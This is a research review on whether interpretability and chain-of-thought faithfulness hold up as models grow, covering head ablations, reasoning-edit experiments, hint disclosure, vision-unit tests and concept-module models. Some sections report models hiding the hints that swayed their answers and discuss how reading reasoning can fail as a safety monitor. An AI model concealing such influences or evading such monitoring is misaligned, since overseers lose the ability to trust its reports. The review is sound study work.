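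The contrast is less sharp in their own figures, at least for Llama, where the top head had 2.6 times the effect of the second. The ratio in Qwen2.5 7B was only 1.7. But the heads in the Qwen models were well past the first layer, so first-layer damage doesn't always explain the concentration in Qwen. Overall, the evidence favours an explanation specific to the Qwen family, perhaps its training or the constants in its attention layers, over grouped-query attention in general.

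### A stricter version

Nobody seems to have repeated Venkatesh's experiment with facts, although improving it would take little work. Researchers could first match the facts on margin by picking, for each model, facts that it gets right by a margin of about 1, then compare the shared facts with those that only larger models get right. If it still took just four ablations in the largest Pythia model for the facts that only larger models get right, weak margins would no longer be a plausible explanation for that low number.

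They should also record the probability of the right answer as they remove heads, because accuracy changes only when another answer becomes more likely than the right one. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) recommends this and several controls, including choosing the heads on one set of examples and testing them on another, and comparing them with random heads from the same layers. The comparison with random heads matters most for Qwen2.5, because it would show whether losing any first-layer head is enough to destroy recall.

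A second task would test whether ablating the heads damages the model generally. Huang found five heads in GPT-2 small whose ablation hurt a copying task much more than ablating random heads did. Four of them were in the first two layers. The evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and it became weaker when Huang repeated the test with more examples. For factual recall, the obvious checks are a task that needs no stored knowledge and the model's loss on ordinary text. Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero would also help, since zeroing it can put the model in a state that did not occur in training.

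Passing all these checks would show only that a head is necessary for recall. To call a few heads a circuit, researchers would also have to show that those heads are enough without the others. They would need to run the same tests on the MLPs too, because otherwise a small count might only mean that most of the mechanism was in components they hadn't tested.

Testing the claim about attention design takes more work because it requires training new models. Venkatesh proposes training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. If researchers trained both versions at several sizes on the same data and ablated the same number of heads at a time in each, they could measure the effects of attention design and size separately.

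## Written reasoning: experiments that vary difficulty as well as size

Researchers can also try to understand a language model by reading its chain of thought. This is far easier than tracing a circuit, and it doesn't get harder as the number of components grows. Many safety researchers hope to monitor models this way. But the text is useful as an explanation only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

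Whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is the easiest part of this to test. If the model would give the same answer whatever the reasoning contained, the reasoning didn't produce the answer.

A model can rely on its written reasoning even if the text doesn't mirror its internal computation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested two ways this could happen. One is that the extra words give the model more time to compute, but the model did no better with rows of dots in place of the reasoning than with no reasoning at all. The other is that the phrasing carries information in a hidden code, but accuracy stayed about the same when a language model paraphrased the reasoning. These results count against both possibilities, though Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's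 real reasoning and compare the text with it.

If a model relies little on its written reasoning, that doesn't prove the reasoning is false. The model might solve a problem internally and then describe the steps accurately, as a pupil might do a sum in their head before writing out the working. In that case, changing the written steps wouldn't change the answer.

### The same benchmarks from 810 million to 175 billion parameters

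Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The table's last column shows roughly the average chance that cutting the reasoning short changed the answer.

| Benchmark | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Effect of cutting it short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
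| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The effect shrank almost steadily as the questions got easier for the model. The model often needed its reasoning for algebra problems but hardly ever for easy science questions, nearly all of which it could answer without reasoning.

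To study size, Lanham and colleagues used models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters and a test that took less compute. They asked each question with and without reasoning and counted how often the two answers differed. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight benchmarks, and more often than any other model on six. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that these models couldn't yet use it. On most of these fixed benchmarks, then, reliance on reasoning rises with size and later falls.

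Part of the fall follows arithmetically from higher accuracy. Each multiple-choice question has one right answer, so a model's answers with and without reasoning can differ only when at least one of them is wrong. The largest model had a 4% error rate on ARC Easy both with and without reasoning, so its answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions. On AQuA, the error rates of 57% and 72% were too high to impose such a limit. The limit falls as models become more accurate on a fixed benchmark, regardless of how they work.

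The test also can't distinguish a model that doesn't need its written reasoning from one that doesn't use it. A model that could have answered without the reasoning may still follow it, and researchers can detect this only by changing the text.

The same study also varied difficulty directly, with sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The researchers left out the two smallest models, which didn't reliably answer with a whole number, but still covered nearly every combination of size and difficulty. Larger models changed their answers less often on sums of every length, while each model changed its answers more often on longer sums. Giving larger models longer sums could therefore make changes either more or less frequent as size increases.

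Small models' apparent reliance on written reasoning for long sums may partly reflect guessing. A model that guesses the total of 16 numbers will probably guess differently the second time, and the test counts this change as reliance.

### Correcting for answer bias

On multiple-choice questions, guessing can have the opposite effect, because weak models often favour one letter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found this when they repeated the size comparison with three families of openly available models. The smallest model, a version of the 70-million-parameter Pythia with extra training, scored 100% on TruthfulQA without reasoning when the options were in their original order, in which the right answer was always A. It scored 26% after the researchers shuffled the options. Adding reasoning left its answers unchanged about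 98% of the time or more, but only because it favoured one letter.

Bentham and colleagues corrected for this bias by asking each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time:

corrected score = (share of answers with the same letter with and without reasoning) / (share with the same letter after shuffling)

A high score means low reliance. A model that always answers A scores 1/1 = 1, while a model that is always right scores 1/0.25 = 4 on four-option questions, because the right answer keeps its letter a quarter of the time by chance. Both would score 1 without the correction.

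The correction made small models look much more reliant by comparison and flattened most of the curve in the Pythia family, but in Llama 2, reliance still fell with size. Accuracy accounts for 74% of the variation in the corrected scores (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the test measures faithfulness at all, since it would imply that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful.

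Some of this correlation probably comes from the correction, which divides by a number that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. But shuffling the options between the two conditions, without dividing by anything, gave an even higher R² of 0.86. We would expect this if the measure mostly reflects the fact that two right answers to the same question can't differ.

Bentham and colleagues also tested whether the model size that relies most on written reasoning depends on task difficulty. If larger models stop needing their reasoning once a task becomes easy for them, reliance should peak at a smaller size for easier tasks. In Llama 2, it peaked at 13 billion parameters for both two-digit and three-digit addition. But they compared only three sizes, so they could have missed a large shift in the peak.

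Their results on two of the benchmarks show the influence of difficulty more clearly.

| Llama 2 model | ARC Easy: right without reasoning | ARC Easy: answer changed | AQuA: right without reasoning | AQuA: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 75% | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| 13 billion | 84% | 17% | 21% | 60% |
| 70 billion | 92% | 8% | 26% | 61% |

Reliance falls by two-thirds on the easy science questions but doesn't fall on the algebra problems. In a second run with shuffled options, the algebra figures were 60%, 55% and 63%. So two fixed-task comparisons using the same models and measure can show different trends. But without reasoning, all three models did little better on the algebra than the 20% expected from guessing, so many of the changes there could be one guess replacing another.

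### A puzzle that models can't solve silently

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoids much of this ambiguity by using a puzzle in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A to D. The model reads a list of 2 to 24 swaps and writes out the full arrangement after each one. Xin then replaces one of these arrangements with a different one and lets the model continue.

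For example, swapping boxes 1 and 2 turns A, B, C, D into B, A, C, D. Suppose Xin changes this to D, A, C, B, and the next step swaps boxes 3 and 4. A model that relies on its text will write D, A, B, C. A model that has kept track of the boxes internally could ignore the change and write B, A, D, C.

The experiment covered 25 models, including eight checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2. These are the results for the Qwen3 models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant:

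| Qwen3 model | Own steps right before the edit | Answer follows the edit | Follows the edit, if own steps were right | Two swaps without writing | Four or more swaps without writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23% | 18% | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 93% | 85% | 86% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 96% | 91% | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 89% | 94% | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 58% | 4% |

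Here reliance rises with size and levels off near 100%, probably because none of these models could do four swaps without writing. Guessing among the 24 possible arrangements is right about 4% of the time, and even the largest model did no better without writing, so it could get the right answer only by using what it had written.

Ability predicted reliance better than size did. Across all 25 models, the correlation between getting the steps right and following the edit was 0.99. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model each got about 93% of the earlier steps right and followed the edit about 85% of the time.

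A model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit correctly, so Xin repeated the comparison using only problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the edit. This raised the smallest Qwen3 model's figure from 18% to 44%, still less than half of the largest model's. Among the 12 models that got the earlier steps right at least half the time, larger ones still followed the edit more often, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Xin concludes that size increases reliance even when correctness is held constant.

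That conclusion may be too strong. A model counts as following the edit only if it carries out every remaining swap correctly, so a small model can get the early steps right and still not count. The smallest post-trained Qwen3 model returned to the true sequence in only 3% of all its edited runs. Much more often, it gave a sequence that matched neither the edit nor the truth (55%) or no usable answer (24%). No model returned to the true sequence more than 6% of the time. So although the ability to use the text clearly grows with size, the small models were mostly failing the puzzle rather than reaching the right answer independently of their text.

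Reliance on written reasoning is most likely to decrease for two-swap problems, where accuracy without writing rises from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. Xin expects models to depend less on short chains of thought as they learn to do without them, but reports how often models follow edits only for all lengths combined. The released data include results for each length, so other researchers could check this prediction.

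The limit may already be higher in models that are better at unwritten reasoning, such as Claude Mythos 5.2. Xin tested no models above 14 billion parameters and switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

The kind of edit matters too. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, whose 2026 experiment Xin discusses, inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models and found that larger models lost less accuracy. An arithmetic error usually contradicts numbers that are still in the question, so a capable model can recalculate. An edited arrangement of boxes looks valid, and a model could detect the change only by redoing all the earlier swaps. A larger model can therefore be better both at catching arithmetic errors and at continuing from an edited arrangement.

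### Two abilities that pull in opposite directions

A simple formula can reconcile the falling trend on easy benchmarks with the rising trend on the box puzzle. Let s be the chance that a model can solve a problem silently, and c the chance that it can solve the problem by using its written steps. If a model uses its text only when it can't do without it, and if s and c are independent, then

reliance = (1 − s) × c

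In this invented example, the same three models do an easy task and a hard one:

| Model | Easy task: s | Easy task: c | Easy task: reliance | Hard task: s | Hard task: c | Hard task: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Large | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On the easy task, reliance rises as models learn to use their text and falls once they no longer need it, while on the hard task it only rises. The benchmarks in the 2023 study resemble the easy task, and the longer box puzzles resemble the hard one. In a capability-matched comparison that kept s constant, only c could change the result.

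Real models don't always follow this rule. Reasoning lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HellaSwag from 71% to 66%, so it must sometimes have made the model miss questions it would otherwise have got right. But the formula shows why matching difficulty is more complicated for written reasoning than for circuits. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solves nearly every 24-swap puzzle when it can write out its reasoning, but without writing it does no better than guessing on puzzles with four or more swaps. Researchers will therefore choose very different tasks depending on whether they match models on accuracy with or without written reasoning.

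### Injected errors and difficulty for the model

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, varied difficulty rather than size. They gave Gemma-2-9B school maths problems (GSM8K), MMLU questions and a collection of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They kept only the questions the model answered correctly in at least three steps. They then changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They classified 21,238 continuations, mostly with the help of another language model.

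| Benchmark | Gemma's accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Carried it through to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The share of errors carried through rises tenfold as accuracy falls. Unlike the split between ignored and corrected errors, this share doesn't depend heavily on the judging model's instructions.

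The type of error could have caused this pattern, because on GSM8K the researchers had changed numbers or operations, while on the other benchmarks they had inserted misleading sentences. Jia and Mu therefore tested both types on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often the errors carried through.

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
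| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading sentence | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error carried through more often on the harder task. The size of a numerical error made little difference, since adding one to a number had almost the same effect as doubling it and adding three. Jia and Mu then ran a regression on all 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the regression explained, the type of error for 0.8%, and the interaction between them for the rest.

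The 98.8% is a share of the variation the regression explains, which may be much less than the total variation, so the figure is less conclusive than it sounds. "Difficulty" in the regression is a ranking of four groups of tasks that also differ in content. In multistep arithmetic, the type of error mattered a great deal. The researchers' explanation is that a changed number directly corrupts an arithmetic calculation, whereas the model can often ignore one in logic or counting tasks. Misleading sentences carried through less often in multistep arithmetic (18.6%) than on MMLU (22.3%), although the ranking places multistep arithmetic two levels higher in difficulty.

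Jia and Mu regard their comparison of 29 MMLU subjects as cleaner evidence. All the questions have four options and the same types of inserted error. The share of errors carried through ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. However, the subjects still differ in content as well as difficulty.

Two people also checked 500 of the continuations. In the randomly drawn part of this sample, they judged that errors had carried through in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% in the original labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong when the answers were words or letters. The human figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks holds but the differences are smaller.

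Jia and Mu interpret their results in terms of how difficult each task is for the model, and the results for Llama-3.1 8B give this some support. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks and carried more errors through on each. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K (55.3%) was close to Gemma's on BIG-Bench Hard (57.9%), yet Llama carried through 12.4% of errors and Gemma 40.9%. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained for reasoning answered only 20.2% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly but carried through just 16.8% of errors. Matching models on accuracy therefore doesn't ensure that they rely equally on their written reasoning when the tasks or the training differ. None of the three models is a larger version of another, so the experiment can't show a trend with size.

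Task difficulty complicates monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. On easy tasks, the model's answer often doesn't depend on its written reasoning, so a mistake there may have no effect and error-free reasoning may have little to do with the answer. On hard tasks, the reasoning is more informative, but the model is also more likely to carry a mistake through to its answer, so a monitor would have to catch the mistake before the model acts on it.

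### Difficulty and the timing of the answer

Editing the written reasoning can show that it affects the answer, but not when the model settles on that answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it is still writing. On MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the start of the reasoning, before a reader could find it in the text. On harder questions, the probes and the reader became more accurate together as the reasoning progressed.

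Besides affecting reliance, greater difficulty therefore seems to make the text a better guide to the model's progress toward an answer. This is closer to evidence that the text matches the model's computation, but a probe for the final answer can't show that the model went through the steps it wrote down.

Another way to vary difficulty is to change the language. A translated question asks the same thing, but a model may know less in a language with little training text. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares languages in this way and splits average reliance into two parts:

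average reliance = (share of answers that depend on the reasoning) × (how strongly those answers depend on it)

When the researchers inserted mistakes into reasoning about questions that require knowledge, models with less training text in a language relied on their reasoning more often but not more heavily. This makes sense if the model can recall some answers and has to work out the rest. On questions that mainly require reasoning, answers in these languages depended on the written reasoning slightly more often but less strongly, so average reliance hardly changed. A comparison across model sizes that reported only an average could hide the same kind of cancellation.

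### Flaws in the text

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the finding that harder tasks make written reasoning more important. Two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models and marked those that didn't seem to reflect genuine reasoning. On LogiQA, they marked 18.18% of the chains for easy problems and 38.25% of those for hard ones.

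The experts judged the text itself and did not change it to see whether the answer changed. They looked for flaws such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided arguments for an answer the model seemed to have already chosen. A model can rely more on its text even when the text has more of these flaws. For example, if a model skips two steps of a hard problem and builds on the faulty result, its text is a poor explanation, but changing that result would still change the answer.

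Shen and colleagues also found raised rates of unfaithful reasoning on very easy problems, where models tended to justify an answer they already had. This agrees with other researchers' finding that models rely little on their written reasoning for easy tasks. On difficult problems, the models were more likely to skip steps or contradict themselves. A single rate of unfaithfulness combines these two failures, so it can be high on both very easy and difficult problems.

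The same study tested whether inserting mistakes could identify the texts that the experts had marked as flawed. Each method received a score from 0 to 100, which combined the share of flawed texts it found with the share of the texts it flagged that were flawed. For Llama 3.1 8B on algebra problems, inserting mistakes scored 66.7, compared with 37.4 for a random classifier. The corresponding scores were 38.3 and 37.0 for Qwen2.5 7B on logic problems, and 15.4 and 37.5 for GPT-4o-mini on biology questions. This agreement is much weaker than it should be if reliance and the experts' judgements measured the same thing.

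### Reliance and disclosure

*Disclosure* is a separate property, meaning that the text mentions what influenced the answer. Suppose a model would normally answer B, but the question comes with a note that a professor believes the answer is C. The model might write three plausible arguments for C without mentioning the professor. If editing those arguments changes its answer, reliance is high even though the model hasn't disclosed the professor's influence. Another model might write that it is following the professor, when its answer was already fixed at C before it wrote anything. That model has disclosed the influence, but its answer doesn't rely on the text.

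In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 openly available reasoning models, with up to 685 billion parameters, acknowledge hints that change their answers. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another gave an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into the answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, Young had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

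The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had almost no relation to size, with an R² of 0.07. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, Young counted the active ones. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters, but they disclosed the hints 56.3% and 81.0% of the time. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models admitted using the stolen answer in 79.4% of cases, but when the hint was that they had given that answer in an earlier conversation, they admitted using it in only 35.5%.

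This doesn't conflict with the trends in reliance. Young didn't test whether changing the reasoning would change the answer, and Xin's box puzzle has no outside influence to disclose. Each model's disclosure rate also comes from a different set of questions, because it counts only questions where a hint changed that model's answer.

The lack of a trend is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the 12 models come from nine families and differences in training could hide an effect of size. The rates also depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68.3% of the hints according to the main judge, but 98.9% according to a combination of keyword matching and three other models. Two OLMo models come closest to a comparison within a model series. The one with seven billion parameters disclosed 56.9% of the hints, and the one with 32 billion disclosed 81.0%. But they belong to slightly different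 versions, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

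## Measures that use ordinary data instead of chosen tasks

All the studies so far began with a chosen task or benchmark. Researchers can also score the parts of a model on a large collection of ordinary text or images and average the scores. If this worked, they could compare models of any size by a single number, without choosing between simple and hard tasks.

### Testing people on single units

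Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tried this with image classifiers. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Two were trained on 400 million web images instead of only the million or so photographs in ImageNet. They picked 84 units at random from each model. A unit is a single neuron or channel, and its activity shows how strongly it responds to an image.

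Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activates it more. Someone who understands what the unit responds to, such as feathers, should choose correctly, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Thirty people judged each unit.

They were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. So neither more parameters nor more training images seemed to make units easier to understand. The nine models weren't a model series, though, and the largest had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest.

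The 80% also overstates how well people understand the units. For each unit, the researchers ranked ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images by activation. The top 180 supplied the examples and the next 20 the test images, so every strongly activating image came from the top 0.016%. When they repeated the test on two models, using images from around the 99th percentile, scores dropped sharply. Units that people understood well in the easy version weren't always understandable in the harder one. Both models were versions of ResNet-50, so the harder test can't show whether model size affects scores on it.

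*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar the images look. The program's average scores for the original models had a correlation of 0.98 with people's, so the researchers applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of about −0.5). The best units scored about 0.95 in every model, so most of the difference between models came from units that were close to unreadable.

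The same study followed one model through training. The model's interpretability score peaked after the first pass through the data, then fell as accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that units first learn to detect simple things such as colours and later switch to more complex ones. If so, more accurate models score worse partly because their units detect more complex things, and the average score mixes the effects of the model and the task, as a capability-matched comparison does.

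Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the original test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32 in 2023, 83% to 80%, but it scores lower when these baselines are subtracted, 23 points to about 26.

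Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click on the part of a new image where a feature is active. They tested six vision transformers. The four general-purpose "foundation" models scored between 71 and 79.7, and a conventional classifier of the same size scored 86. A smaller version of that classifier scored 80.3, so the one direct comparison of sizes favours the larger model. But to find features they could compare fairly across models, the researchers again had to choose inputs. They used a fixed set of 559 photographs and took the features that mattered most to each model's predictions on them.

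### Models built around named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs report the most encouraging trend of this kind in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained two families of models across three orders of magnitude of compute. One predicts the next token, and the other, a diffusion family, fills in masked tokens.

Both families have a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the model's activity at each position into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, each with a name and a description. The model learns the unknown concepts without labels, and the residual is what remains. The three parts sum to the model's activity, so a token's logit is the sum of their contributions.

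Unlike Gao and colleagues, who measured capability on ordinary code but interpretability on 20 chosen tasks, Madsen and colleagues measured both mainly on ordinary text. Their *concept loss* is the error (cross-entropy) in predicting which known concepts a passage contains. *Independence loss* is proportional to the average squared covariance between the coordinates of the known and unknown parts, and is zero if they have no linear overlap. *Concept contribution* is

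(|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |ε|)

where k, u and ε are the amounts that the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual add to a token's logit. For *known concept alignment*, the researchers list the tokens that each concept promotes most, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the concept's name and description.

All four metrics improved with compute in both families. Madsen and colleagues fitted each one with the curve

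m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

where C is the training compute and e is the value that the metric approaches as compute grows without limit. A second fit used the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately. It matched the smaller models better, and it showed that concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameters, whereas alignment improved mainly with tokens. The researchers then used both fits to predict the metrics of Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters.

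| Metric | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Three of the four predictions are close with either method. Madsen and colleagues count the fourth, independence loss, as a pleasant surprise because it was lower than predicted from compute alone. But the second fit predicted less than half the measured loss, so by that standard the large model did much worse than expected.

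The metrics didn't improve steadily during the large model's training either. Independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, to about 2.7, and alignment peaked in the first third. The team then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with a changed recipe, partly to fix the independence loss. The measured values in the table were taken after this extra training, at 1.35 trillion tokens in total. The smaller models didn't need or get the extra training.

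### What the concept metrics leave out

The metrics test whether the concept module works as its designers intended. They provide little information about how the model selects which concepts to activate, because that happens in the transformer layers before the module. For example, if a model solves an equation and the module attributes the answer to a concept called "algebra", a reader learns the topic but not how the model solved the equation.

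Even within the module, a high concept contribution score can overstate interpretability, because it counts unknown concepts, which have no names. Madsen and colleagues note that removing the residual would raise the score to 1 by construction, whatever the concepts meant. The score also uses absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still raise it. If the known concepts add 3 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 6/7, or 86%, although the residual alone accounts for the final logit.

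Independence loss may automatically be lower for larger models, because its formula divides by the square of the model's width. If each coordinate of the known part covaries with only one coordinate of the unknown part, and by the same amount in every model, doubling the width halves the loss without making the concepts more separate. The fixed library of 33,000 concepts is another confound. The concept module makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so some of the improvement may come from representing the same concepts in a larger model.

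The results of a practical test were less favorable than the metrics. Near the end of pretraining, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's own vector to its activity. The concept appeared in the text slightly more often than when they asked for it in the prompt, but writing quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of the less common concepts, roughly a third of those tested, never became active however strongly the researchers steered. They attribute this to the lack of steering during training and added some later.

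The trend also applies only to models with such a module. It suggests that developers who are willing to build in this kind of structure can keep it as models grow, but it can't show whether ordinary language models become easier to interpret.

### An average is also a choice of tasks

In the notation used earlier, y(N, d) is the measure for a model of size N on inputs of difficulty d. Let w(d) be the share of the data with that difficulty. The average over the data is then

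Y(N) = Σ w(d) × y(N, d)

Every model gets the same data, so the weights w(d) don't change with N, and the trend in Y is the weighted average of the fixed-task trends. Averaging over ordinary text is therefore a fixed-task comparison across many tasks, with the most common tasks weighted most heavily.

Much of ordinary text is easy for models of every size. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, followed individual predictions through the training of Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The tokens on which a 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving after a tenth of its training were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, and larger models had stopped improving on them too. However, *R2R* (2025), which compares a small and a large model on 7.6 million tokens, reports that the two diverge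 more often on rare tokens and where the small model is unsure.

The same pattern appears in image classification. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) found that all the models tested got the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images right and the same 11.5% wrong. Differences between the models became clear only after both groups were removed.

Interpretability tools can add to the bias. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a layer's activity with a few active features, and researchers often judge it by its average error. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that this error is lower for common tokens than for rare ones. An average over ordinary text therefore gives the most weight to the tokens the tool handles best.

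Measures that use ordinary data still depend on which data is chosen. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models describe features of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and then use the descriptions to predict when each feature would be active. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections of text. Even between two collections of general web text, the ten best-scoring features overlapped less than they would have by chance. A difference of a few hundredths between two model sizes could easily come from the choice of text.

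An average can hide a decline. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how much of a model's prediction people can explain.

| Tokens | Share of the text | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models predict them well | 95% | 80 | 90 |
| Only the large model predicts them well | 5% | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 100% | 79 | 87 |

The average rises by 8 points even though the score halves on the tokens where the large model has gained an ability. If the score on those tokens fell to zero, the average would still be 85.5. With these scores, the average would fall only if those tokens made up more than a quarter of the text.

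### Reporting the hard inputs separately

Researchers can run both models on the same text, group the tokens by how well each model predicts them, and report the interpretability score for each group. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes a method that could help with the grouping, because it finds specific kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the interpretability scores, and include enough rare text to fill the smallest group.

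The small model's score of 60 in the example still needs careful interpretation, because it measures how well people can explain a poor prediction, whereas the large model's 30 measures how well they can explain a good one. Comparing the large model's own scores, 90 and 30, is more informative. They show that people understand the large model much less well where it outperforms the small one.

Nobody seems to have split an interpretability score in this way. Meding did something similar for accuracy, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) comes close for explanations. It takes cases where a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preferred a wrong token on an instruction-following task, and separates those that larger Qwen3 models corrected from those they didn't. It then estimates how far each part of the prompt pushed the model towards the wrong token. In the corrected cases, the instruction,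 the query and the answer so far all pushed the larger models away from the wrong token. In the uncorrected cases, the pattern was nearly the same at every size. This helps explain why the larger models succeeded, but it doesn't measure how well anyone can understand them.

Madsen and colleagues could probably make the split without training anything new. They already have models of many sizes and calculate concept loss and concept contribution on held-out text, so they would only need to recalculate both measures on the passages that their larger models predict well and their smaller ones don't.

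## How published studies choose their tasks

An average over ordinary text includes hard inputs, though it gives them little weight. Most circuit studies exclude them before the analysis begins because of how researchers choose tasks. The model must usually answer correctly, and in a comparison of sizes, the small models must also be able to do the task. The prompts must fit a template with a one-token answer, and it helps if someone has studied the task before. The study is then published only if the analysis works well enough.

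Each condition makes sense for a single study, but together they determine which tasks the field has evidence about. A condition creates an optimistic bias if it makes large models look easier to interpret than they are, and a pessimistic bias if it makes them look harder.

### Tasks that small models can do

The circuit-finding part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses four models and five tasks, counting the easier and harder science questions as separate tasks. They report results for only 11 of the 20 model-task combinations. For each one, they built circuits of ten sizes and measured how far each circuit's faithfulness was from 1. The table gives the average distance for the best method, where a perfect match would score 0 and randomly chosen connections score about 0.7.

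| Model | IOI | Question about a colour | Addition and subtraction | Easier science questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.02 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.01 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | 0.06 | – | 0.04 | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

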